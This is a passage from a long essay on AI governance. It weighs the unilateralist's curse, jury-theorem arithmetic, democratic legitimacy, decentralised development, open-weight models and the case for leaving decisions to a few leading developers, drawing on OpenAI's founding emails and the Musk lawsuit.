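The unilateralist's curse comes from the same arithmetic. The result of a majority vote depends on the median member of the group, but when anyone can act alone, it depends on the most optimistic member. When V is −1, enlarging the group from 5 people to 21 cuts the chance that a majority wrongly approves from 3 percent to about 0.01 percent, but raises the chance that at least one person goes ahead alone from 58 percent to 97 percent.

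Condorcet's jury theorem, taken literally, implies that if 100,000 voters were each right just 51 percent of the time, their majority would almost never be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, attribute this implausible result to the assumption that voters err independently. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never speak to one another, but they have all read the same reports suggesting that the banks are sound, so they are likely to make the same mistake.

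Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer in 80 percent of decisions, and each voter then has a 70 percent chance of being right. In the other 20 percent, the evidence is misleading and each voter's chance is 30 percent. Overall, one voter is right 62 percent of the time, a majority of five 70 percent, and a majority of an enormous electorate 80 percent. No electorate can exceed 80 percent, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes such a group as, at best, "as good as the facts".

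Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. The table gives the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead when five people judge it.

| Errors | Anyone may act | Majority must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 41% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

If people all make the same error, adding more of them does no additional harm when each can act alone, but it also does no good when they vote. AI companies read the same research and hire from the same small pool of specialists, so their errors are probably far from independent. If so, a vote among them would help less than the first row suggests.

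Discussion can make this worse. It gives everyone more evidence, but it can also spread a mistake through the whole group. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a finding that American intelligence agencies before the Iraq war did not use their own procedures for challenging assumptions, such as "red teams" and devil's advocates, because their presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes was so strong. A group can guard against this by recording its members' separate judgements before they talk.

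### The objection from history

Mavericks have done a lot of good, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the world would have been better off if everyone had always followed their principle. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), said that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. The published version drops Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the war in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong.

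They offer three replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Centuries of gambles on science could also amount to one large bet that succeeded by luck. Or unilateral action may have offset a tendency to defer too much to authority.

The model shows how such an offset would work. Suppose a discovery is worth +1, but a prevailing doctrine lowers everyone's estimate of it by 2. A majority of five investigators would approve it only 3 percent of the time, while at least one would go ahead 58 percent of the time. These figures are the same as for the harmful project, but here the investigator who goes ahead is right, so ending unilateral action without weakening the doctrine would do harm.

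So the dispute is partly about which bias is stronger today. Bostrom and colleagues think science now rewards originality and the old deference has faded. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, replies that conformity, group loyalty and the punishment of dissenters still hold people back almost everywhere. Its examples of good unilateralists include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery in the American South.

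Neither example is strong evidence against collective decisions about dangerous technology. Slaveholders were not well-meaning people who had misjudged the common good, and the enslaved people who stood to gain most had no vote. Semmelweis could try his idea on one ward and stop if it failed. The essay's better point is that advocates of caution should name specific harms instead of relying on a general suspicion of people who act alone. But Collingridge's dilemma makes this difficult for a new technology, because its harms are hard to predict before it is widely used.

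Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society has already dealt with many of the cases. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should pass it on for testing even if rivals would not, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. Markets likewise depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless.

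The earlier numbers support Armstrong's view. If later checks prevented nine tenths of the harm from bad projects, free action would be the better rule even if there were only one project worth +0.2 for every harmful one.

Armstrong thinks the curse still matters for rare disasters, for poorly regulated fields and for new technologies, where no later check is ready. His example is leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to detect or control the pollution. He wrote that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three problems.

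### A vote of the public, or of those able to act?

The voting rule that Bostrom and colleagues propose gives a vote only to those who could carry out the project. For the most capable AI models, the voters would be a handful of companies and perhaps a few governments, which is not what most advocates of collective decisions want. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a wider vote but do not settle who should be included.

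One reason to widen the vote is that the people able to act may be a biased sample. People who thought a technology harmful may never have learned to build it, and its builders may profit from it. Suppose all five insiders overestimate a project's value by 1, on top of their individual errors. On average they would then judge a project worth −1 to be worth 0, and a majority would approve it half the time. Adding more insiders with the same bias would not help. Five equally well-informed outsiders without the bias would approve the project only 3 percent of the time.

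Outsiders usually know less, however. If their errors were three times as large, a majority of five outsiders would wrongly approve the project 27 percent of the time. With 101 outsiders, that would fall to about 0.3 percent, provided their errors were independent. If they all relied on the same misleading news coverage, adding more of them would help little.

The argument from error therefore supports including outsiders when insiders share a bias and outsiders can learn enough to judge. It doesn't require a vote of the whole public, because in this example about a hundred independent voters are already so reliable that millions more would add almost nothing. A random sample that has time to study the evidence might do better than a referendum, which is part of the appeal of the assemblies that Landemore and her co-authors recommend.

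A small body of experts might do better still, because in Condorcet's setting, adding less competent voters can make a majority less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply from the philosopher David Estlund that rests on fairness rather than accuracy. He accepts that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could fairly object to being ruled by the rest.

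The jury theorem also assumes that people are voting on a question that already has a correct answer, such as whether an AI system will resist being shut down. There may be no correct answer to how much danger people should accept in return for faster medical progress, in which case no voting method can find one.

### The argument from legitimacy

If a company could predict perfectly that its technology would do more good than harm, the argument from error would give it no reason to consult anyone. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that acting alone could still be unacceptable, because some unilateral solutions are illegitimate even where the prediction might succeed.

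The basic idea is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because without one they are subject to forces they can hardly control. Warren (2017) traces this idea through recent democratic theory in *The All Affected Interests Principle*. *The Right to AI* (2025) points out that AI systems already influence who gets a loan or a university place, and concludes that citizens should be able to deliberate on how these systems use data, what their goals are and how people can seek redress.

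*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews several ways philosophers have developed the idea. Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that someone who knows best is entitled to rule. A surgeon may know that an operation would help a patient, but that does not give the surgeon a right to perform it. Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's life, whether or not that power is used. On this view, people who depend on an AI developer's goodwill are less free, however well the developer behaves.

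Openness alone doesn't meet these objections. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published a "constitution" setting out what the model should value and how it should act. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) praises its seriousness but argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. Readers can criticise the constitution, but the company decides whether to change it.

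A defender of the companies might answer that people impose risks on one another all the time, as drivers do on pedestrians without asking permission. Elected legislatures set the rules for driving and have also allowed companies to develop AI, so in a sense the public has had a say in both. This is a reasonable reply to citizens of the country where a company operates, at least if their legislature has seriously considered the matter, but a poor one to everyone else, who would share the danger without having had a vote for that legislature.

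Advocates of collective decisions also have to distinguish having a say from giving consent. If 51 percent of people vote to accept a risk of catastrophe, the other 49 percent bear it against their will. Rost mentions researchers who think nobody may build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without humanity's explicit consent. If this meant everyone had to agree, every person would have a veto. Suppose only the 193 member states of the United Nations had a veto, and their errors were independent, as in the earlier model. Even a project worth +2 would pass only about 1 percent of the time. Advocates therefore usually ask for less than unanimous consent, and have to explain why the minority should accept the result.

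Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the case more angrily. It says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that the company was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, and complains that no such board exists. The article also says the public would probably end the enterprise if it could vote. The surveys it cites don't establish that. In one, half of American adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, but people can worry about a technology and still want it.

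### Who counts as affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), present it as an alternative to democracy based on territory, which gives foreigners no way to influence decisions that profoundly affect them.

The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because voters must be identified before the vote, but who is affected depends on the result. A government's decision to approve a powerful AI system may have worldwide effects, while the effects of refusing may be small. The political philosopher Robert Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Lagerspetz, in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, considers this the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then no longer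 serves its original purpose of setting boundaries for a group of voters, since almost everyone could claim a say in almost everything.

The objection that a worldwide electorate is absurd is much weaker for superintelligence. If the technology could endanger everyone alive, a worldwide electorate is the right one. The objection still applies to ordinary decisions, such as whether a city's schools should use an AI tutor. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* treats the principle more modestly, as a way to judge who deserves inclusion because a decision affects their essential interests, and does not offer it as a design for political institutions.

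People may also be affected to very different degrees. Suppose a data centre would harm each of 1,000 villagers by 10 units and benefit each of 100,000 city dwellers by 0.05 units. Total losses would be 10,000 and gains only 5,000, but with equal votes the city dwellers would win by a hundred to one. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting votes by each voter's stake, which would reverse the result here. Another proposal they examine gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them use more of it on the decisions they care about most. Weighting votes by stakes requires someone to measure the stakes, however, and that person would have considerable power over the result.

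Future generations cannot vote. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that this doesn't violate the all-affected principle, because present decisions cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. Many philosophers accept a related point, that a large decision changes which people are later born, so those people cannot complain that they would otherwise have been better off. Most people would still see something wrong with leaving their descendants a ruined world, and if they are right, the all-affected principle leaves out something that matters in such a decision.

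AI systems might eventually have a claim to a say too. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) considers a hypothetical AI, Emma, whose mind is similar to an ordinary adult's, and argues that giving her no say over the rules she lives under would plausibly wrong her. The argument depends on her having interests like a person's, so it has little bearing on systems that lack them.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

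In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, issued a public appeal that combines the arguments from error and legitimacy. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

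The demand for scientific consensus mainly addresses error. A few confident developers could not go ahead on their own estimate of the danger unless most of the relevant scientists agreed with it. The demand for public buy-in is separate, so the prohibition would stay until the public accepted superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it safe.

The early signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and prominent figures from the political left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Rost reports more than 133,000 signatories by April 2026. This shows unusually broad support, but signatories are self-selected, so even a very large number of them cannot show what the public as a whole thinks.

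The institute's own poll is better evidence. Futurism's *Steves Unite* reports that about 64 percent of the Americans polled said nobody should build superintelligence until it could be proven safe or controllable, and only 5 percent favoured rapid, unregulated development. These answers support the condition about safety, but they don't show that people also want a right to refuse once scientists are satisfied. The poll also covered only one country, while the risk would be worldwide.

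The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It could mean a steady majority in opinion polls, a vote in a national legislature, a referendum, or the agreement of most countries. These tests could give different answers, and a government that wanted to go ahead would have good reason to choose the easiest one to meet. The vagueness probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign. As the statement is worded, the prohibition would remain in force by default if nobody could agree on how to measure public support.

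## The case for leaving the choice to many independent developers

A collective decision usually commits everyone to the same choice. If a legislature or an assembly picks one design, work on the others may stop. If it refuses them all, nobody learns how any of them would have turned out. Some people who worry about early commitment therefore want no common choice. They would let companies, universities and individuals each back the design they think best, so that different people keep several paths open.

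### Knowledge that no central body has

The economist Friedrich Hayek supplied the main argument for this view in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Writing about economic planning, he argued that everyone plans, and that the real dispute is over whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many competing people should each plan for themselves. He placed monopoly, where an organised industry does the planning, halfway between the two, and remarked that few people like it when they see it. His argument therefore doesn't support leaving AI to two or three leading companies.

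In Hayek's account, much useful knowledge exists only in scattered pieces. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and someone in a factory knows which machine is standing idle. These facts change daily and disappear when officials compile statistics, so a central board can never collect them all. Prices convey some of this information instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

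Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the experts. Whether an AI model could help a terrorist make a weapon is mostly a scientific question, and a specialist laboratory can probably answer it better than a thousand software firms. Knowing what a particular hospital needs from a model is closer to the local knowledge Hayek described, such as a shipper's knowledge of which ships are sailing half-empty. The case for many independent developers is therefore stronger on what to build, and for whom, than on how dangerous a model is.

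In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) argued that competition is useful because it reveals facts that would otherwise stay unknown, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. On this account, a planner cannot simply ask developers which design will improve fastest, because the developers don't know either. Hayek admitted that competition is a costly way of finding out, and that nobody can measure how well it works in the cases that matter, since nobody knows what it failed to discover. We can only compare societies that relied on competition with those that didn't. He thought history clearly favored the societies that relied on it, but the two groups also differ in many other ways.

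Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, argues that even if markets did choose the wrong keyboards and nuclear reactors, their critics would still have to name a better procedure that was available at the time. He asks for evidence that governments get stuck on bad standards less often, and he expects politics to make the problem worse. Klein quotes David's answer that the power of competitors to correct one another's mistakes deserves serious consideration but that nobody should take it on faith.

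### Innovation without permission

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer drew a rule for new technologies from similar ideas. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that inventors generally should not need officials' approval before they develop and release something new. Under his rule, people who want to restrict a technology in advance have to show that it would do serious harm, and society deals with other problems as they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he describes as requiring developers to prove that an invention is harmless before they may use it.

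Thierer argues mainly that people learn by trying things, including from their mistakes, so a ban that prevents harm also prevents learning. One of his examples is 23andMe, which sold a $99 genetic test. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered it to stop marketing the health information in the kit, and later let it offer only a limited version. Thierer considers the loss of such services a harm that regulators rarely see.

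A simple statistical argument also supports his rule. Suppose a single judge would wrongly reject a good but strange design 70 percent of the time. If ten independent investors are each just as likely to reject it, all ten will do so only about 3 percent of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). This is the same effect as the unilateralist's curse, applied to projects that deserve to go ahead.

Thierer says that some cases may call for precaution, provided that somebody first rigorously compares the benefits and costs. But Collingridge's dilemma makes that comparison hard for a new technology, so a great deal depends on the default when the evidence is unclear, which under Thierer's rule is to let the developer go ahead.

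When Thierer applied the rule to AI, he asked for a central decision. In testimony at the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (Thierer, 2025), he urged Congress to override state laws on the most capable models and put federal bodies in charge of their safety. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, and he argued that companies selling nationally would have to obey the strictest large state, so California would be deciding for everyone. That is a fair point, since the most cautious state would have something close to a veto. But a federal override also gives up some variety in rules to protect the variety of products. The White House made a similar recommendation to Congress on 20 March 2026, which Free State Foundation's *White House to Congress* (2026) welcomed as an end to the "patchwork" of state laws.

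In his testimony, Thierer also argues for uniform rules because AI systems have strong economies of scale and become more valuable as more people use them. This is awkward for the case as a whole, because in Arthur's model such increasing returns drive the market to a single design. They are therefore also a reason to doubt that a free market in AI would keep many designs in use.

### Concentration and experiment

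In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) draws on the history of computing to argue that central control works well when a country is copying or refining existing technology, but badly when nobody knows what to build next.

The Soviet Union is Frey's clearest case. Nikita Khrushchev backed a counterpart to Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. The country had enough talented scientists, but government officials directed all the work. In California, inventors moved between start-ups running many different experiments at once. Japan is a subtler case because its system had worked well. By 1980, close coordination between Japanese carmakers and their suppliers had helped make their workers 17 percent more productive than American ones. About two thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Frey argues that when the profits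 in computing moved from hardware to software, the same coordination kept out newcomers who might have moved into software.

Government action played a significant part in his American example. Antitrust policy forced IBM to sell its software separately from its machines, and it broke up the telephone company AT&T shortly before the commercial internet took off. Entrepreneurs could try new things partly because the state had restrained the companies best placed to stop them. The history supports dispersed choice, but it does not show that a market left alone will stay dispersed.

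Frey thinks AI is moving the wrong way, away from independent development. He reported in 2025 that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI controlled about 70 percent of the commercial market for language models, and that Nvidia supplied about 92 percent of the specialised chips used to train them. Large technology companies were buying stakes in promising start-ups, and clauses in employment contracts made it harder for engineers to leave and start rival firms. In China, the government was favouring politically reliable firms, although DeepSeek, a less connected firm, had proved to be among the most innovative.

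One piece of Frey's evidence was out of date when he published it. He wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold in five years and still scored only about 5 percent on a reasoning test called ARC, while smaller, different approaches passed 20 percent. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76 percent on the first version of the test, according to ARC Prize, which runs it. It is unclear from the score alone how much of the gain came from size and how much from new methods. The difference matters because, by Frey's own reasoning, central control would suit AI quite well if the remaining progress came mostly from enlarging a known design.

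Frey's theory is also hard to test. In a largely admiring review of his book *How Progress Ends*, Gardiner (2025) doubts that its terms are precise enough to test rigorously against the available data. A historian who already knows that a planned industry failed will be tempted to conclude that it had reached the frontier, where Frey expects planning to fail.

### How one chooser can drop the better design

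In *Tortoises and Hares* (1991), the economist Robin Cowan models a central authority that chooses between technologies whose merits nobody knows and learns about each one by using it. The authority can do better on average than an uncontrolled market, but one technology still eventually takes over, and it need not be the best one.

His thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, develops the same idea. The authority uses one technology in each period, and that technology improves with use. Each use brings an immediate benefit and some information about how good the technology is. An authority that looks ahead will sometimes use the technology that seems worse, just to learn more about it. But doing so means giving up some immediate benefit, so at some point it stops. If the better technology has performed poorly by chance until then, the authority abandons it permanently.

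A smaller example, without any improvement from use, shows how this happens. Everyone knows that design B succeeds half the time. Design A really succeeds 60 percent of the time, but the chooser does not know this and begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After n trials of A with s successes, the best estimate of A's success rate is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Before any trials, the chooser's estimate for A is one half, the same as for B, so the chooser loses nothing by trying A. The first trial has a 40 percent chance of failing. If it fails, the estimate falls to one third, and a chooser who follows the estimate switches to B. The chooser learns nothing about A while using B, so the estimate never recovers.

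Even after an early success, a chooser who keeps A only while its estimated success rate is at least one half has a 67 percent chance of eventually dropping it, because failures are likely to outnumber successes at some point.

A well-run authority would be more patient. Suppose it values later benefits less, giving each trial 5 percent less weight than the one before. After one failure it should try A again, since a success might lead to a design worth using for years. If the second trial also fails, its estimate of A's chance of success drops to one quarter, and further trials are no longer worthwhile. A fails its first two trials 16 percent of the time, and the authority then gives up the better design despite reasoning correctly.

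Suppose that five choosers each follow their own estimate and do not copy one another. All five abandon A after one trial only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). Any of them may have bad luck later, so the chance that all five eventually drop A is higher, about 13 percent, but still well below the 67 percent for a single chooser of the same kind. In the other 87 percent of cases, at least one keeps using A, and the rest can see how well it is doing.

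In this example, a chooser loses little by trying a bad design. If A really succeeded only 40 percent of the time, each chooser would try it about five times on average before giving up, and would have half a success fewer than if they had used B from the start.

When technologies improve with use, early luck matters more. In *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the authority eventually knows that it will use only one technology from then on, which never happens if technologies don't improve with use. In the simulations, stronger learning effects brought lock-in sooner and made an inferior winner more likely. The thesis's case study is the light-water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate the world market despite mounting evidence that it was inferior.

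### When independent choice fails

Cowan's thesis finds that central control raises the expected value of the whole series of choices compared with a free market. The example suggests that this is because a central authority takes later users into account, while someone who will buy only one machine gains nothing from what later buyers learn from it. If buyers arrive one after another and can see earlier results, each follows the current estimate, and together they behave like the impatient chooser who drops A 67 percent of the time.

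A developer that owns technology A has more reason to persist, since it would collect the later profits. But it needs investors who will pay for several failures, and they may interpret a failure the same way everyone else does.

The five choosers also did well only because each ran a separate trial. If four of them wait to see how the first one fares and then copy it, a single failure leads all five to give up on A, and the chance of that outcome rises from 1 percent to 40 percent. Sharing results honestly can have a similar effect. If all five try A once, pool their results and follow the combined estimate, they drop A whenever at least three trials fail, which happens 32 percent of the time. All five then make the same mistake, even though each has better information than one trial could provide.

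AI companies share so much research and so many suppliers that there are probably fewer independent experiments than companies. Ten firms that fine-tune similar models on similar chips may be more like one decision-maker than ten independent ones.

Harm to outsiders is a more serious problem. In the example, a failed trial harms only the person who runs it. Suppose instead that each trial has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident that affects other people. One chooser who runs five trials has about a 5 percent chance of causing at least one accident. If five choosers run five trials each, the chance of at least one accident is about 22 percent. The additional trials that protect A from bad luck also create more chances of an accident, and a developer who does not have to pay for accidents will run too many trials.

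Thierer would rely mainly on existing laws about consumer protection, discrimination and data security, which also apply to harm done with AI. This is reasonable when someone can identify the victims and the company can compensate them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that such laws cannot be enough on their own for a technology with great military power. Few people would let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons and wait to see what happened. They add that people who want no new rules for AI often tacitly assume that it will not become very powerful.

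### Open-weight models

A developer can spread choice more widely by publishing its model's weights, which lets outsiders modify the model as well as run it. The lag between these open-weight models and the best closed ones matters because users can choose independently only among models they can get. The strongest open-weight models, including the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, have generally trailed the best closed ones by months rather than years.

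If open models are only a few months behind the leading companies' models, many users can refuse those companies' terms without giving up much. Published weights also let others keep using and developing a model after its owner drops it, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. A university that could never afford to train a frontier model can still alter an open one and test whether a different kind of training makes it safer.

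Hundreds of modified versions of Kimi would provide less variety than hundreds of independently developed models, because they would share Kimi's architecture and much of its training. They would differ in behaviour and use, but a flaw in the common base could affect all of them. If most outside researchers built on the same free model, increasing returns could even come to favour its design.

Wide access also increases the number of people who can act alone. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it to cause a disaster, independently of the others. With five holders, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.05 percent. With 10,000 holders, it is 63 percent. Most holders would be harmless, and many would use the model to build defences, but a single exception could be enough to cause a disaster. A company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall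 weights that other people have copied. Winter and Bullock note that a company with secure weights can delay a release until protective measures are ready, whereas someone who has stolen the weights can use the model at once. Anyone who downloads the weights legally can also do so.

Publishing weights therefore keeps technical paths open but removes the option of withdrawing a model later. The lag between closed and open models can reduce this conflict. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a closed model, which gives companies and governments some months to prepare before others can download something similar. Six months may be enough to repair widely used software once someone has found the flaws, but it is much too short to build new vaccine factories. A sensible rule on publication would probably depend on what a particular model can do, which someone would have to test before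 release.

### Common rules that leave several paths open

A public decision can require fair trials of several designs instead of choosing a winner. Variety then no longer depends on developers being independent. In the earlier example, a public fund could guarantee ten trials of A before anyone compared it with B. The chance that A looked worse would fall from 40 percent after one trial to 17 percent after ten, and to about 6 percent after fifty. If A really succeeded only 40 percent of the time, the ten guaranteed trials would mean one fewer success on average, which is a small loss for a technology with large effects.

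Somebody still has to decide which designs to fund. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* separates choosing which research strategies to pursue from dividing resources among the chosen projects, and a fund could get either wrong. Several funders with different tastes would reduce the risk that one committee's prejudice excludes a design everywhere. The American defence department's research agency, founded in 1958, offers some encouragement. Gardiner quotes Frey on the irony that such a hierarchical institution funded academics who deeply distrusted central authority.

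Simulation and electronic networks also make it affordable to maintain rival designs for much longer, according to the foreword to a paper by Cowan and Foray. This helps most when simulation can replace real use. If harm appears only after millions of people have adopted a technology, as in Gans's example of a social media algorithm, society would still need real users for each design.

Expiry dates also keep a path open, because a rule that has one lapses unless legislators renew it, and its supporters have to make their case again when people know more. Legislators can put an expiry date on a ban on a technology, after which developers are free to use it, or on a ban on regulation, after which regulators are free to act. Thierer proposed a temporary ban on regulation to a committee of Congress in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.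 A version that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years reached the Senate in 2025, where senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

AI can change a lot in ten years. Winter and Bullock describe a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but the limit would have been largely obsolete a few months later anyway, because DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock suggest letting an agency update such definitions, or writing rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test for a dangerous ability. Such a trigger follows the technology better than a date does, though someone has to run the test and report the result honestly.

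These suggestions are part of the strategy that Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but prepare to regulate competently if they have to. Companies would report on their most capable models, and employees who revealed serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would hire experts, test models and help companies guard their secrets. The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

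They call the strategy radical because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that if AI may bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution, even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. But the same reasoning would justify almost every measure, so it gives little help in choosing between them. Governments already struggle to recruit AI specialists, and two good programmes may need the same ten people.

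Radical optionality keeps a government's choices open, but it leaves companies free to converge on a single design, which is the concern of Cowan's model. Officials might receive excellent reports on that design and still have no alternative to it. Adding parallel funding would solve part of this problem, because the government would pay to keep other designs in use while it learned about the leading one.

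Winter and Bullock expect the objection that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. They reply that most of their proposals give governments information and skill but few powers to command anyone, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They deliberately left out wider emergency powers. As an example of the danger, they cite the dispute between the American Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. They concede that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to take the same steps.

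## The case for letting a few leading developers decide

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, in a message published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If people were going to build AI anyway, Altman thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

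Altman argued that somebody would build AI, so it had better be somebody careful. He didn't say that a handful of companies should choose the course of AI for everyone, and few people say so outright. Leading developers still mostly defend their position with Altman's argument. Anthropic, for example, says in Claude's constitution that it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

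### Why the people at the front might choose well

OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave a fuller version of the argument. The company's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Its leaders thought they could influence AGI's effects only by building the most capable systems themselves, because advocacy "alone would be insufficient". The reasoning is that people learn what a model can do by training it and working with it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds that the company's best safety work came from its most capable models.

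Developers can also act faster than a legislature. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes OpenAI's strategy of "iterative deployment", in which the company releases each new level of capability, learns from how people use it and corrects its course. This is what Gans calls learning by doing, and it depends on the same condition, that people can survive the first mistakes. Speed is useful when a company has to withdraw a faulty model over a weekend, but it matters less when the company is deciding whether to build a more dangerous one, unless a rival is close behind.

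Another reason to let a few developers decide is that the public would need evidence that may be dangerous to publish. Evidence that a model can help design a pathogen, for example, may itself help somebody design one. OpenAI said in its Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to make it publish less research. The danger is a good reason to keep instructions secret, but it doesn't show that the public can't decide on the risk. Legislators already decide on weapons programmes whose details only a few of them see.

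Finally, when a small group decides, it is clear who is responsible. Before OpenAI opened, Altman proposed bylaws under which the board would have to consent to the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule. If such a release went wrong, everyone would know which directors had approved it, whereas no particular person is responsible for the result of a referendum. But this is of little use if the people harmed cannot remove the directors or hold them liable.

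### A company or a country

Another version of this view would have one national project decide. People have long mixed up the two versions. Altman's 2015 email proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, but he meant a private project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Two years later Greg Brockman, another founder, sketched a path in which OpenAI would begin as a nonprofit, become a company in 2018 and end as a "Government project", with question marks for the date. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a publicly funded programme to reach AGI first.

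A government can guard secrets better than a company can, and unlike a company, it can order domestic rivals to stop and claim that voters chose it. A single project also avoids much of the unilateralist's curse, unlike a group of competing companies, each convinced that it is the careful one.

However, the curse returns if a second country starts its own project, and people in other countries have no vote in either project. The secrecy that makes a national project attractive also makes it harder for voters to control. Most members of Congress did not know what the original Manhattan Project was when they approved money for it. And if nonplus is right that heads of government account for most of the risk of extreme power concentration, moving the decision from companies to a government increases the main source of that risk while removing a smaller one.

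### The founders' struggle over control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they expected a nonprofit to raise, and began negotiating over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so it had reason to choose emails that made him look bad, but the main exchange also appears in the court record.

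Musk's plan is a rare description of how a small private body might govern AGI. He wanted a board of about twelve, or perhaps sixteen if the board turned out to be "deciding the fate of the world". Every member would understand technology deeply and have "strong & sensible morals". Investors in a round that he dominated would appoint four directors, and the other founders would have three seats. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove anyone else.

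Musk wrote that he would have control at first but that this would "change quickly". Under his rules, though, his four directors could outvote the other three, and any two of them could stop the board from growing, so his control would have ended only when his own appointees allowed it.

On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them that it was extremely important to him. The founders had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they saw no sense in building a company in which Musk could do the same. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and how that related to his "political goals". Musk replied nine minutes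 later that discussions were over.

A defender of private control could say that Musk's colleagues recognised the danger and stopped it without the public's help. But they nearly accepted his terms. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had been afraid to raise their concerns, and that they had not pushed on control because they were thinking about their financial return. They were able to refuse only because Musk did not yet have the power he was asking for.

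Musk left the board in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by adding a for-profit arm. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that he had sued too late, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, though the judge suggested it would be difficult.

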